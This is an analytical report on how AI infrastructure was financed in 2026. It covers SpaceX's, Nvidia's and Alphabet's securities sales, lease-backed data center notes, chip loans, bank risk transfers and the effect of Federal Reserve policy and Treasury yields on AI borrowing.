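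US companies had sold $85.5 billion of convertibles by early June, against a record $140.5 billion in all of 2025, according to Dealogic data in ION Analytics' *US convertible issuance races toward another record as AI financing demand grows* (2026). Computer and electronics companies sold two thirds of that. At the same pace, sales would total almost $200 billion in 2026.

However, the count includes $19.25 billion of Alphabet's preferred shares, which made up 90% of June's total up to that point. Holders must convert them and have no right to get their $1,000 back, so they are closer to common shares than to convertible bonds. Without them, the pace would be about $150 billion a year, still a record but not by much.

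Some companies were selling convertibles that paid no interest. Bryan Goldstein of Matthews South, who advises companies on convertible sales, told ION Analytics that demand was very strong but could cool if terms became too favorable to the companies.

### SpaceX's listing and bonds

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, also became an AI company in February, when it bought Musk's AI developer xAI. It listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on June 12 in the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history. The Next Web's *SpaceX taps the bond market for the first time to fund AI* reports that the company sold shares at $135 each and raised about $75 billion. The total grew to $86 billion, presumably because the banks used an option to sell 15% more shares.

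Eleven days later SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds, even though it had $100.8 billion in cash. Most of the money was meant to repay a $20 billion bridge loan from March. Such a loan lets a company delay going public if markets turn bad, according to Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026).

Much of the debt was older than SpaceX's AI plans. Musk's purchase of Twitter, now X, left banks holding $13 billion of loans in 2022, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt* (2026). xAI bought X in 2025 and borrowed another $5 billion. SpaceX then bought xAI and used the bridge loan to pay off the existing lenders. So only about $5 billion of the $25 billion bond sale was new money, and counting the full amount as borrowing for data centers would be misleading.

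The refinancing also raised SpaceX's interest bill. The bridge loan had an interest rate of 4.58% at the end of March. The DESK's *SpaceX seeks bridge loan relief with mega bond issuance* lists coupons from 5.350% on bonds due in 2031 to 6.650% on bonds due in 2056. In return, SpaceX got more time to repay, because a bridge loan falls due soon and the bonds run for years or decades.

Investors ordered nearly $89 billion of the bonds, 3.6 times the amount sold. The 10-year bond paid a spread of 1.4 percentage points, about 0.4 points more than similarly rated debt, according to Treasury & Risk's *SpaceX's $25 Billion Bond Sale Meets Skepticism from Debt Investors* (2026). The higher spread costs SpaceX about $24 million more a year on the $6 billion of 10-year bonds, which are due in 2036.

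The caution was reasonable, since SpaceX's free cash flow was about −$14 billion in 2025 and it lost another $4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale* (2026). Its cash would cover seven years of deficits at the 2025 rate, but the deficit had more than doubled in a year. *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) reports that JPMorgan expected the company to raise $375 billion of debt from 2026 to 2030, an average of $75 billion a year, or three times the size of June's sale. By July 17, SpaceX's shares had fallen below $135, and its bonds yielded about as much as junk bonds.

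### Anthropic and OpenAI

In early June Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to list. Each had already raised more than $100 billion from private investors. *Wall Street Is Rushing to Fund the AI Bonanza* suggested that their listings, together with SpaceX's, could make 2026 the biggest year ever for money raised in IPOs.

AI developers' fundraising matters to people who own hyperscaler bonds. If OpenAI sells shares and spends the money on Oracle's cloud, OpenAI's new shareholders are in effect helping Oracle pay its bondholders. But if share buyers lost interest in AI developers, Oracle could lose revenue at a time when it would struggle to sell its own shares.

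### Why Nvidia borrowed $25 billion

On June 15 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, sold its first bonds since 2021. It had planned to raise $20 billion but raised $25 billion, five times as much as in 2021. Orders reached $85 billion, 3.4 times the amount sold. The bonds came in seven parts, with maturities from 2 to 30 years and coupons from 4.250% to 5.625%, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Prices $25B Multi-Tranche Senior Notes Offering* (2026).

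Nvidia had no urgent use for the money. Its free cash flow was $49 billion in the most recent quarter, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Eyes $20B Debt Sale as AI Cash Flow Soars*, enough to produce $25 billion in about seven weeks. Officially, the bonds were for general corporate purposes, including repaying older debt. But a source told Reuters that the main aim was to create a liquid benchmark for the cost of Nvidia's credit (*Nvidia to raise $25 billion in first corporate bond sale*, 2026).

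A benchmark is useful because investors can't easily judge a fair spread for a company with few bonds in the market. Once Nvidia has large bonds of several maturities that trade daily, anyone can look up what lenders charge it to borrow for 5 or 30 years, which makes its next bond easier to price. It could also help lenders price debt that Nvidia guarantees, such as that for the Ohio campus it agreed to back two months later.

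The same aim helps explain why Nvidia borrowed only $25 billion when investors had ordered more than three times that. Reuters reports that Nvidia, unlike the hyperscalers, wanted to keep its spreads low. A company that needs the cash for construction can't be so selective.

Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale* (2026) presents the sale as part of a wave in which even the most cash-rich companies need investors to finance the AI build-out, though this describes Amazon or Oracle better than Nvidia. *Nvidia raises over €21.5bn in first bond sale since 2021* (Mealha, 2026) takes the orders as a sign of strong appetite for AI, but they are better evidence that investors trusted Nvidia to pay its debts.

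### Confidence in AI, or a limit to debt?

Some people saw June's fundraising as a sign of confidence. Investors bought nearly every kind of security on offer, from shares to 30-year bonds, and riskier companies could raise money again. CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out AI chips, had trouble with lenders in 2025 after delays to its data centers. By June 2026 it had raised more than $20 billion that year, and its spreads had narrowed by about 4 percentage points.

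The share sales are better evidence of investors' confidence than the bond sales, because shareholders bear more risk than lenders. Alphabet first offered $30 billion of ordinary and preferred shares, and investors bought $40 billion. But SpaceX's shares fell below their listing price within five weeks.

The other reading was that companies sold shares because debt alone could no longer pay for the build-out. This is convincing for Oracle, whose lenders were already nervous, and for SpaceX, which was using up cash and had only just begun selling bonds. It is too strong for Alphabet, which kept selling bonds after its share sale. Alphabet was protecting its ability to borrow in 2027, at the expense of existing shareholders, whose stake in the company shrank.

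## June 2026: how banks found buyers for more AI debt

In June, Alphabet and Nvidia could raise money almost any way they liked, but smaller companies building data centers had fewer choices, and some banks were nearing their limits on lending to them. Reuters reported on June 29 that bankers were finding new ways to sell growing amounts of AI debt. They were selling hyperscalers' bonds in foreign currencies and designing bonds around data center leases, some signed before construction began. Lenders were also changing how they financed chips and passing some of their risk to investment funds.

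### Notes backed by a data center lease

A small developer with land and a power connection can't borrow $800 million on its own credit, but it can borrow against the rent if Amazon has signed a 15-year lease. Amazon gets a data center without selling bonds to pay for it, and the money comes from high-yield investors, for whom Amazon's own bonds yield too little.

Cipher Digital, a former bitcoin miner, used this method in June. Its subsidiary Stingray Compute, a special purpose vehicle, set out to sell $810 million of notes to build a data center in Andrews, Texas. Amazon had agreed to rent the whole building for about $2 billion over 15 years, and the parent company, Amazon.com, guaranteed the rent, according to Cipher Digital's *Form 8-K* (2026). Banks marketed the notes at a yield of about 6.25%, according to The Next Web's *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*. Cody Gunsch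 of Morgan Stanley, one of the banks running the sale, told Reuters the sale was nine times oversubscribed, which implies orders of more than $7 billion.

Two weeks later, SpaceX sold bonds of the same maturity with a coupon of 5.350%. Stingray's buyers earned almost a percentage point more, even though a much stronger company than SpaceX had guaranteed the rent. The extra interest compensated them for the risk that the building would be late and for the need to refinance the notes in 2031.

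Cipher gave investors this illustrative schedule, which assumes a 6% coupon.

| $ million | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income from the lease | 74 | 112 | 116 | 119 |
| Interest | 31 | 44 | 41 | 38 |
| Repayment | 27 | 45 | 51 | 57 |
| Left for Cipher | 16 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
| Still owed at year-end | 783 | 737 | 686 | 629 |

Stingray's repayments depend on the cash the project produces, whereas most data center notes have a fixed repayment schedule. Lenders receive $1 of every $1.25 of income.

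The notes fall due in 2031, when Stingray will still owe roughly $600 million, or about three quarters of what it borrowed. It will have to borrow again to repay them. That should be possible if Amazon is still paying rent, because about $1.5 billion will remain due under the lease. Even at an interest rate of 9%, a new $600 million loan would cost $54 million a year in interest, less than half the annual rent.

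### If construction is late or the tenant leaves

Stingray owes interest from the day it sells the notes, about $49 million a year at 6%, but Amazon's first rent isn't due until April 2027. Some of the borrowed money covers interest during construction, and the schedule includes a $45 million reserve, enough for another 11 months. Cipher has promised to provide the rest if the money runs out before the building is finished. Amazon pays any construction costs above $735 million, or $10.5 million per megawatt.

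So Amazon carries the risk of a large cost overrun, and Cipher carries most of the risk of a delay. A delay longer than Cipher could afford would hurt the lenders. Fitch rated Cipher's first notes of this kind BB- because of "elevated completion risk", according to Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining’s $1.4 billion secured notes at ‘BB-‘* (2025). Those notes, for a different Texas data center, paid 7.125%.

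Once the lease begins, Amazon can't end it just because it no longer needs the space. Cipher's filing mentions this protection only from that date, so the lenders are most exposed in the first ten months. If Amazon withdrew before then, they could take over the unfinished building and look for another tenant. If they finished it and found one at three quarters of the planned rent, the building would earn about $84 million a year, still enough to pay $49 million of interest and some of the debt. The lenders would face serious losses if nobody wanted the building, and the same lack of demand could easily be why Amazon had left.

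Some leases give the tenant more ways to leave. Three projects rented by the AI cloud company Fluidstack sold nearly $11 billion of bonds, all with some guarantee from Alphabet. Deep News' *Credit Ratings for AI Data Center Bonds Show Stark Divergence* summarizes Citigroup's comparison of the three. Alphabet guaranteed one lease in full, another at a 25% rent discount, and the third at a rent tied to operating costs. One contract lets both Fluidstack and Alphabet leave if construction runs more than six months late. Only the $3.25 billion project in Louisiana, which has the full guarantee, a capped construction price and no exit right, got an investment-grade rating.

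Oracle agreed to pay rent on its Michigan data center from a fixed date, whether or not the building is ready. That deal received Fitch's highest rating in this market so far, and KBRA (2026) rated its $14 billion of notes BBB. Oracle is a much weaker company than Alphabet, but its promise covered the risk that worried lenders most, a delay in construction.

Reuters reported that banks had sold about 15 lease-backed deals to high-yield investors since 2025. According to White & Case's *US AI-linked issuance brightens in divergent global high yield picture*, technology companies sold $36.2 billion of US high-yield bonds in the first half of 2026, almost double the year before and nearly a quarter of all such sales. The largest data center bond sale it lists was for $5.7 billion, seven times the size of Stingray's.

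### Chip loans repaid in installments

Chips are much worse security for a long loan than buildings are. With an ordinary bond, the borrower still owes the full amount at the end, when the chips are oldest and worth least. This is the main reason for the shift Ajmera reported in June toward shorter chip loans that borrowers repay in full over time.

Suppose a company buys $1 billion of chips and borrows $800 million of the price at 8%. The chips lose $200 million in value each year. The company repays the loan in four equal annual payments of about $242 million.

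| $ million, end of year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest paid | 64 | 50 | 34 | 18 |
| Loan repaid | 178 | 192 | 207 | 224 |
| Still owed | 622 | 431 | 224 | 0 |
| Value of the chips | 800 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| Owed on an ordinary bond, before final repayment | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

If the company repays in installments, the chips are always worth at least $169 million more than the loan. With an ordinary four-year bond, the lender would be owed $800 million at the end, with only $200 million of chips as security. Installments also cut the total interest from $256 million to $166 million. But the company has to pay $242 million in the first year instead of $64 million, so it needs paying customers from the start.

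The schedule protects the lender less if chips age quickly. If they lost a third of their original value each year, they would be worth $333 million after two years, and the company would still owe $431 million. The lender would then depend on the customers' contracts.

CoreWeave borrowed $3.1 billion against chips and contracts with two large customers, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Moody's rated the loan Ba2 and Fitch rated it BB+, both just below investment grade. The interest rate was 4.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for short-term dollar loans. If CoreWeave drew the whole amount, that margin alone would cost about $140 million a year.

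### How banks make room for more lending

A bank usually limits how much it can lose on any one company, counting loans and derivatives together, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Hyperscaler Debt Flood Brings Derivatives Bonanza* (2026). Currency swaps with Amazon can therefore reduce how much a bank can lend it. Suppose a bank has a $5 billion limit for Oracle and has already used $4.8 billion. To lend another $500 million, it first has to shed $300 million of exposure.

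A bank that has lent to Oracle could buy credit default swaps on $300 million of the company's debt. At 150 basis points, the swaps would cost $4.5 million a year. If Oracle defaulted and its lenders recovered 40% of their money, the seller of the swaps would pay the bank $180 million. Hedge funds were among the sellers in May, and banks' growing need for protection gave them a chance to charge more. The bank keeps its loan and its customer, but now has to trust the seller to pay.

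These swaps are an imperfect hedge for a data center loan. If the builder of an Oracle data center failed but Oracle kept paying its own debts, the bank could lose money on the loan and receive nothing from the swaps.

Selling the loan removes that problem, if the bank can find a buyer. JPMorgan, MUFG and other banks had spent more than six months trying to sell about $38 billion of construction debt for Oracle-leased data centers in Texas and Wisconsin, according to Tech Newsday's *Banks look to offload AI data centre debt* (2026). Some tried to sell at a discount. A bank that sells $500 million of loans at 98% of face value loses $10 million but frees up $500 million of lending room.

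Banks were also discussing significant risk transfers, in which a bank keeps its loans but pays investors to cover part of the losses. For example, investors might cover the first $250 million of losses on $2 billion of loans.

| | 200 loans of $10 million | 4 loans of $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Loans that default | 5 | 1 |
| Loss if half the money is recovered | $25 million | $250 million |
| Left of the investors' $250 million | $225 million | Nothing |

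Banks traditionally used these deals for large, varied groups of loans, like those in the first column, but AI loans are closer to those in the second. Frank Benhamou, a portfolio manager at Cheyne Capital, said investors expected "to be paid a bit more" because there were so few operators and so much construction risk.

Matthew Moniot of the fund manager Man Group said that with loans this big, "Banks very quickly start choking." Both men work for potential buyers of this risk, who gain if banks feel pressure to sell. But banks had already spent six months on the Oracle loans, which supports what the two men said.

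### Bonds backed by many data centers' rents

Once a data center is finished and rented, its owner can pool its rent with rent from other buildings and sell bonds that pay investors from the pool, which is called a securitization. The owner can use the proceeds to repay the construction loans, and the banks can then lend to the next project. The bond buyers take over the risk that tenants stop paying.

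Suppose ten data centers, each with one tenant, back the same bonds. Each earns $10 million a year, and the bond payments total $80 million a year. The owner can lose two tenants and still pay, while a bond backed by only one of the buildings would fail if its tenant left. Pooling the buildings helps less if all the tenants rent space for AI, because a fall in demand for AI could make several of them leave at once.

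KBRA rated $3.25 billion of loans A+, backed by a group of data centers owned by the developer QTS. The loans rely on the same kind of pooled rent as the bonds. Market consultants estimated that every tenant was paying less than the current market rate, so QTS could probably replace one that left without lowering the rent, as long as data centers remain scarce.

In *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?*, the investment adviser Cambridge Associates puts expected data center securitizations in 2026 at more than $30 billion, up nearly 50%. Oracle alone raised slightly less than $30 billion in a single day in February.

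### Hybrid bonds

A hybrid bond is a bond with some features of shares. In a bankruptcy, its owners are repaid after ordinary bondholders, and the company can usually postpone interest without defaulting. In return, the company pays them a higher interest rate. Rating agencies often treat half of a hybrid bond as equity, so the company can borrow with less damage to its rating, and it can still deduct the interest from its taxable profit.

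If Oracle sold $10 billion of hybrids at an interest rate one percentage point above that of its ordinary bonds, it would pay an extra $100 million a year in interest, and rating agencies would count only $5 billion of the hybrids as debt. Selling $5 billion of new shares would have a similar effect on its rating, but at June prices the new investors would have owned about 0.8% of the company.

US companies sold $44 billion of hybrids in 2025, up from $7 billion in 2023, according to GlobalCapital. None of the five hyperscalers had mentioned using them by June 2026, and GlobalCapital argued that most should wait. Four of the five had ratings of A1 or better and could raise equity directly. Alphabet's share sale was almost twice the size of all US hybrid sales in 2025 yet diluted its shareholders by only about 2%, so a hybrid would look like expensive debt by comparison.

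Hybrids also wouldn't bring the largest companies many new lenders. A very large sale would be more than the specialist funds could buy, so most of it would go to investors who already buy the company's ordinary bonds. Those investors would earn slightly more for taking slightly more risk, but they might still be close to their limits on lending to that company.

A company that waits to sell hybrids until shareholders are unwilling to invest more may find bond buyers nervous too. But the carmaker Stellantis attracted €19 billion of orders for a €5 billion hybrid sale in March, shortly after a downgrade and during the war in Iran. Oracle was the most likely of the five to sell hybrids, because its rating was the most at risk.

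### Was there really no sign of saturation?

Reuters wrote in June that there were "no signs of saturation". Stingray's orders supported this, as did the low new-issue concessions across the investment-grade market. But some investors in the same report were less sure. Victoria Fernandez of Crossmark Global Investments liked the hyperscalers' bonds but said it would be a concern if the companies kept returning to borrow more. Alphabet and Amazon were already returning to the market. Teddy Hodgson, a Morgan Stanley banker, said investors were asking how much more debt the companies would need if they were now selling shares as well.

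Jeff Given of Manulife Investment Management said demand would be there as long as hyperscalers and data centers were willing to spend more. Their willingness to spend explains why they would keep borrowing, but not why investors would keep lending to them. The unsold Oracle loans were already a sign of saturation in one part of the market. Stingray's sale was weak evidence about the rest of the market, because $810 million is a tiny amount for high-yield funds to absorb and the tenant was Amazon.

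Amanda Lynam of Goldman Sachs later estimated that the five companies could still borrow about $510 billion in the dollar investment-grade market, according to Deep News. Goldman expected them to borrow $400 billion in 2027 alone, some of it in other currencies.

Investors soon became more demanding, and several of the new deals turned out to be expensive.

| Sale | Tenant or linked company | Amount ($ billion) | Yield | Cover ratio |
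|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stingray, June 2026 | Amazon | 0.81 | About 6.25% | About 9 |
| Applied Digital, June 2026 | CoreWeave | 1.59 | 7% | – |
| QTS, August 2026 | Microsoft | 3.9 | 7.228% | About 6 |
| CleanSpark, September 2026 | Meta | 2.276 | – | Over 4 |
| Blue Owl affiliate, September 2026 | CoreWeave | 1.1 | 9.25% | – |

QTS and CleanSpark both drew orders far larger than the debt they were selling, but their borrowing was expensive. QTS paid a yield close to junk levels on a bond rated investment grade, according to 鲍's *科技基建融资代价高昂，黑石QTS以垃圾债利率发行投资级债券，认购达六倍*. Orders of $23 billion let the banks lower the yield by only 0.4 percentage points. CleanSpark (2026) sold its notes in September, and The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reports that the company had to make big concessions to investors. The attractive yield then drew about $10 billion of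 orders, according to 东方财富网's *Meta关联数据中心垃圾债因需求火爆而溢价发行* (2026).

The change was clearest for data centers rented to CoreWeave. In June, Applied Digital paid 7% to borrow for one, down from 10% in November 2025, according to Stan (2026) in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*. By September, a company linked to Blue Owl paid 9.25% for another, about 2.7 percentage points more than similarly rated bonds, according to 赵 in *AI算力融资正被重新定价*. The projects differ, but S&P named the second project's dependence on a single junk-rated tenant as a key risk.

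By October, developers and AI cloud companies had raised $37 billion from junk bonds for US data centers in 2026, more than four times the 2025 total, and yields had reached double digits, according to MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026). Replacing short loans with longer-term debt had also become harder. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reports that the AI cloud company Nebius took a 364-day bank loan while investors and borrowers in the high-yield market waited for the US midterm elections.

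Loans backed by a strong customer held up better. CoreWeave's own bonds, sold in June at 9.675%, were yielding about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). But Ehsan (2026) reports in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* that in late November, banks were preparing a multibillion-dollar loan to the same company at about 7%. The rate was lower because Meta's contract backed the loan.

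## June 2026: interest rates and the Federal Reserve

A company that borrows pays the yield on US government bonds, or Treasuries, plus whatever spread lenders charge. The 10-year Treasury yield was about 4.5% in June 2026 and 5.29% at the end of September. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, influences that yield indirectly by setting a target for the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. Investors decide what yield they want on longer loans based largely on where they expect the Fed's rate to go.

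### Kevin Warsh's first meeting

On June 17 the Federal Open Market Committee, the 12 Fed officials who vote on rates, finished its first meeting under Kevin Warsh, President Trump's appointee as chair. In its statement, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced a 12-to-0 vote to keep the target range at 3.5% to 3.75%. It attributed high inflation partly to supply shocks, including in energy, and promised that the committee "will deliver price stability." The statement was unusually short, as Rugaber (2026) reports in *Federal Reserve keeps rate unchanged*, and dropped earlier wording that had pointed to a cut as the next move.

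Consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to April on the measure the Fed uses for its 2% goal, and its staff estimated 4.1% for May. Core inflation, which leaves out energy and many foods, was 3.3% in April. In the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for June, the staff attributed the high inflation to tariffs, higher energy and other costs from the war in the Middle East, and the surge in demand from the AI buildout.

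According to Schneider (2026), officials expected inflation of 3.6% at the end of 2026, up from the 2.7% they had projected in March, and 2.3% at the end of 2027. Their median projection for the federal funds rate was 3.8% at the end of 2026 and 3.6% at the end of 2027.

A reporter at Warsh's press conference counted nine officials who projected a rate increase by December. That count is consistent with the median projection of 3.8%. If the 18 officials other than Warsh split evenly between no change (3.625%, the middle of the existing range) and one quarter-point increase (3.875%), the median would be 3.75%, which rounds to 3.8%. Warsh submitted no projection and played down the others, joking that his colleagues had used pencils with big erasers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026). He also said that the Fed's policy seemed somewhat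 restrictive for housing, but that he would struggle to say the same of financial markets.

Treasury yields rose by 25 to 30 basis points in the six weeks after the meeting, partly because the Fed had sounded tougher than investors expected, according to the Federal Reserve's July minutes (2026). Near-term inflation expectations implied by bond prices fell over the same period, so the whole increase was in real yields, which are yields after expected inflation. The Fed's staff attributed much of the fall in expected inflation to technical factors, though it also seems to reflect investors' confidence in Warsh's promise.

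### From June to early December

The committee held rates again on July 29, with three members voting against the decision (Federal Reserve, 2026). By then, market prices implied a rate increase by September, while the median respondent to the Fed's survey of market participants expected no change that year or the next.

On September 16 the committee voted 12 to 0 to raise the range to 3.75% to 4%, according to *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision* (Rogers, 2026). Investors had correctly predicted the increase. *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it was the first in three years and that officials projected no cuts through 2027. Trump had long demanded lower rates.

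On October 28, the committee voted 10 to 2 to leave the interest rate range unchanged. Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack wanted another quarter-point increase, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026). Rogers (2026) reports in *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show* that the minutes call the decision "a close call". By December 1, traders fully expected an increase at the December 9 meeting.

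The 10-year Treasury yield moved much more than the Fed's own rate.

| Date in 2026 | 10-year Treasury yield |
|---|---|
| June | 4.49% |
| September 30 | 5.29% |
| About October 6 | "Above 5.3%" |
| About October 28 | 5.05% |
| October 30 | 4.94% |
| About November 24 | 4.92% |
| December 1 | 4.98% |

The reading above 5.3% comes from an AFP report in The Straits Times, which calls it the highest since 2002. Treasury data in EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October* (2026) show 5.29% on September 30, so the yield needed to rise only slightly in the following days to reach that level. 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.92%* (2026) puts the top of the recent range at 5.3%. AFP's figure is therefore about right, but the peak was brief. On December 1 the yield was 4.979% in Asian trading, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury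 Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026), and it passed 5% again that day, according to Once's *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%* (2026).

Between June and the end of September, the Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a percentage point, while the 10-year Treasury yield rose by 0.8 percentage points. Treasury yields mattered more than the Fed's rate to a company selling 30-year bonds.

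### How interest rates reach AI spending

Interest rates affect the companies most directly through the cost of new debt. Goldman Sachs expected the five companies to sell about $250 billion of bonds in 2026. If yields on all those bonds were one percentage point higher, the companies would pay an extra $2.5 billion a year, about a third of one percent of their $750 billion in capital spending.

That percentage slightly understates the burden, because the companies spend the $750 billion once but pay the interest every year. Under the assumptions used earlier for $100 billion of data centers, $750 billion of data centers cost about $123 billion a year in wear and interest, and the extra $2.5 billion of interest adds 2% to that. If the companies borrow another $400 billion in 2027 at the higher yields, the extra interest rises to $6.5 billion a year, which is still less than 1% of the $778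 billion that Goldman expected their operations to bring in during 2026.

Higher yields don't affect the interest on fixed-coupon bonds that a company has already sold, so the $159 billion of bonds sold by early June cost the companies the same after September's rate increase as before it. But CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan has a floating rate, set 4.5 percentage points above a short-term benchmark that moves closely with the Fed's rate. A quarter-point increase would add up to $7.8 million a year to the company's interest.

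Bondholders lose money when yields rise. Suppose someone pays $1,000 for a 30-year bond with a 5.5% coupon, and yields then rise to 6.5%. A new $1,000 bond pays $65 a year, while the old one pays $55. The old bond's price has to fall enough to make up for the missing $10 a year over 30 years. Discounted at 6.5%, those missing payments are worth about $131 today, so the bond loses about 13% of its value.

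An insurer that bought the bond to match its long-term promises to customers may not mind the loss much, but a bond fund has to show it to its investors, who may take their money out. After losses like these, funds tend to ask the next borrower for a higher yield or shorter bonds.

Higher yields also lower the value investors place on profits that are years away, because investors could earn more in the meantime by lending to the government. If investors had wanted a return of 8% a year on a company's shares and now want 9%, $100 of profit expected in ten years would be worth about $42 to them today, down from $46.

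| $100 of profit, received after | 2 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value today at 8% | $86 | $46 | $21 |
| Value today at 9% | $84 | $42 | $18 |
| Fall in value | 2% | 9% | 17% |

Higher interest rates should hurt AI companies' shares more than those of a supermarket chain, because AI companies are spending now for profits they mostly hope to earn later. A lower share price matters most to a company such as Oracle that is selling shares to pay for data centers.

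According to the Federal Reserve's September 2026 minutes, the rise in US share prices in 2026 came entirely from higher actual and expected profits, while prices fell relative to those profits. That fall is consistent with higher yields holding shares back, though it could have other causes. The overall rise also shows that higher profits can outweigh a higher discount rate. In July the Fed's staff noted that the extra return investors could expect from shares over bonds had been lower in recent history only during the dot-com bubble. That left shareholders with little protection if the expected profits didn't come.

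Higher rates can determine whether a weak borrower survives. An example would be a specialist cloud company that earns $1.2 billion a year before interest and has to refinance all of its $10 billion of debt.

| $ million per year | Interest rate 9% | Interest rate 10% | Interest rate 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings before interest | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Interest | 900 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Left over | 300 | 200 | 0 |

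Each extra percentage point of interest takes a third of what the company had left, so three points take all of it. The Fed's staff found in July that the typical lower-rated company's earnings already covered its interest by an unusually small margin, while investment-grade companies could still service their debt comfortably.

### Had the AI buildout become sensitive to rates?

In June, Ehsan argued that investors in the hyperscalers could no longer ignore the Fed, as they had been able to for a decade, because every extra basis point on a long bond raises the cost of AI chips bought with debt. One basis point on $250 billion is $25 million a year. Under Goldman's 2026 forecast, the five companies' operations bring in that much about every 17 minutes.

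The companies' spending plans are a better test, and higher borrowing costs don't appear to have held them back. Between June and the end of October, as the 10-year yield climbed above 5%, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all raised their plans. Microsoft's fell, at least partly because of late deliveries.

Oracle is more vulnerable. Ehsan reports that it planned to raise roughly $40 billion in the fiscal year to May 2027. If all of that were debt, an extra percentage point of interest would cost $400 million a year, which is small for a company expecting revenue of $90 billion or more. But Oracle was already spending more cash than it took in, so it would have to raise money to pay the extra interest too. Bonds rated in the BBB range, like Oracle's, yielded an average of 6.03% on October 27, according to EconoTimes' *ICE BofA BBB Corporate Index Yield Stood at 6.03% on Oct. 27* (2026). Oracle also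 has to keep its investment-grade rating, because a downgrade to junk could easily raise its borrowing costs by more than a quarter-point Fed increase would.

Specialist cloud companies are even more exposed to interest rates, but Treasury yields were only a small part of their trouble in 2026. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose by more than five percentage points between June and mid-October, while the 10-year Treasury yield rose by less than one. Nearly all of the increase in CoreWeave's yield therefore came from lenders' doubts about the company.

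The June claim therefore holds for AI shares and for the weakest data center builders. Alphabet's and Amazon's interest bills were too small to change what they built. Higher rates would affect these two companies mainly if customers such as AI developers and smaller cloud companies could no longer raise money to pay them.

### Was the AI trade moving from Nvidia to the bond market?

A bolder version of this argument is that the AI trade was moving from Nvidia to the bond market. On this view, investors would learn more about the boom from the interest rates lenders charged than from Nvidia's share price, and would gain or lose more of their money in the bond market.

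Ehsan's article comes close to this thesis. It quotes CNBC's Kate Rooney, who said tech investors were learning "what it is like to be an investor in an old economy." Neither Ehsan nor Rooney recommended swapping Nvidia shares for bonds. Ehsan told readers to watch the 10-year yield because it sets the value of distant AI profits. Ehsan also thought investors were already separating companies that could earn a return on their spending from those that were merely spending.

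Lenders became choosier. By late July, the hyperscalers' spreads had widened relative to those of other investment-grade companies, and they were still wide in September. Lenders also trusted some builders more than others. CoreWeave's yields rose sharply, while the largest companies could still borrow.

Treasury yields rose by about 35 basis points between the Fed's July and September meetings, but companies that benefit directly from AI infrastructure spending still did better than the rest of the stock market. The Nasdaq 100, an index made up largely of technology companies, then dropped about 7% between late October and late November, judging by the closing prices on 24/7 Wall St.'s page and on its earlier *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs Back Above 5% After Fed Decision* (2026). Shares fell even though the 10-year yield went from 5.05% to 4.92% over the same weeks, which should have supported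 them.

On December 1, share prices moved Treasury yields, rather than the reverse. Shares had recovered the day before, so fewer investors wanted the safety of Treasuries and yields rose, according to Morningstar. The 10-year yield was not the main reason AI shares fell that autumn.

The gap between 10-year and 2-year Treasury yields narrowed from 0.74 percentage points in February to 0.29 in June. Ehsan also cited this as a sign that bond investors were questioning the growth story. The Fed's June minutes instead suggest that strong economic data had led investors to expect higher rates from the Fed. Such expectations raise short-term yields most. The gap was still positive on December 1, at 0.21 points, so the inversion that Ehsan described as a recession signal had not happened.

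### Does AI borrowing raise the government's own yields?

AI borrowing could also raise Treasury yields. If investors have a limited amount to lend and buy more AI bonds, the government may have to offer a higher yield to sell its own. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, told AFP that someone who might have bought a Treasury bond could buy Microsoft's instead. However, Microsoft had not sold any bonds that year when he gave the example, and buying one of its existing bonds from another investor would not have financed new borrowing.

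The argument is plausible. According to the Fed's September minutes, market commentators cited competition for capital from AI debt as one reason for higher yields. This competition was thought to raise the term premium, the extra yield investors want for lending for 10 years instead of making a series of short loans. According to the June minutes, foreign central banks and other official buyers, who care little about price, had been giving way to private investors in the Treasury market. This shift supports the argument because private investors are more likely to compare a Treasury with an Amazon bond.

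However, the Fed was reporting what market participants said and did not estimate the effect. The same passage mentions strong economic data, expected rate increases, the war, and uncertainty about the Treasury's bond buyback program.

The size of the borrowing suggests a small effect on long-term yields. Morgan Stanley's forecast of $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 implies an increase of at least $285 billion over 2025, slightly less than 1% of US GDP. Budget forecasters commonly use a rule of thumb that extra federal debt worth 1% of GDP raises long-term yields by 2 or 3 basis points. AI companies sell a lot of long bonds, so their effect could be larger. Even an effect five times as large would be no more than 15 basis points, compared with the 80-basis-point rise in the 10-year yield between June and the end of September.

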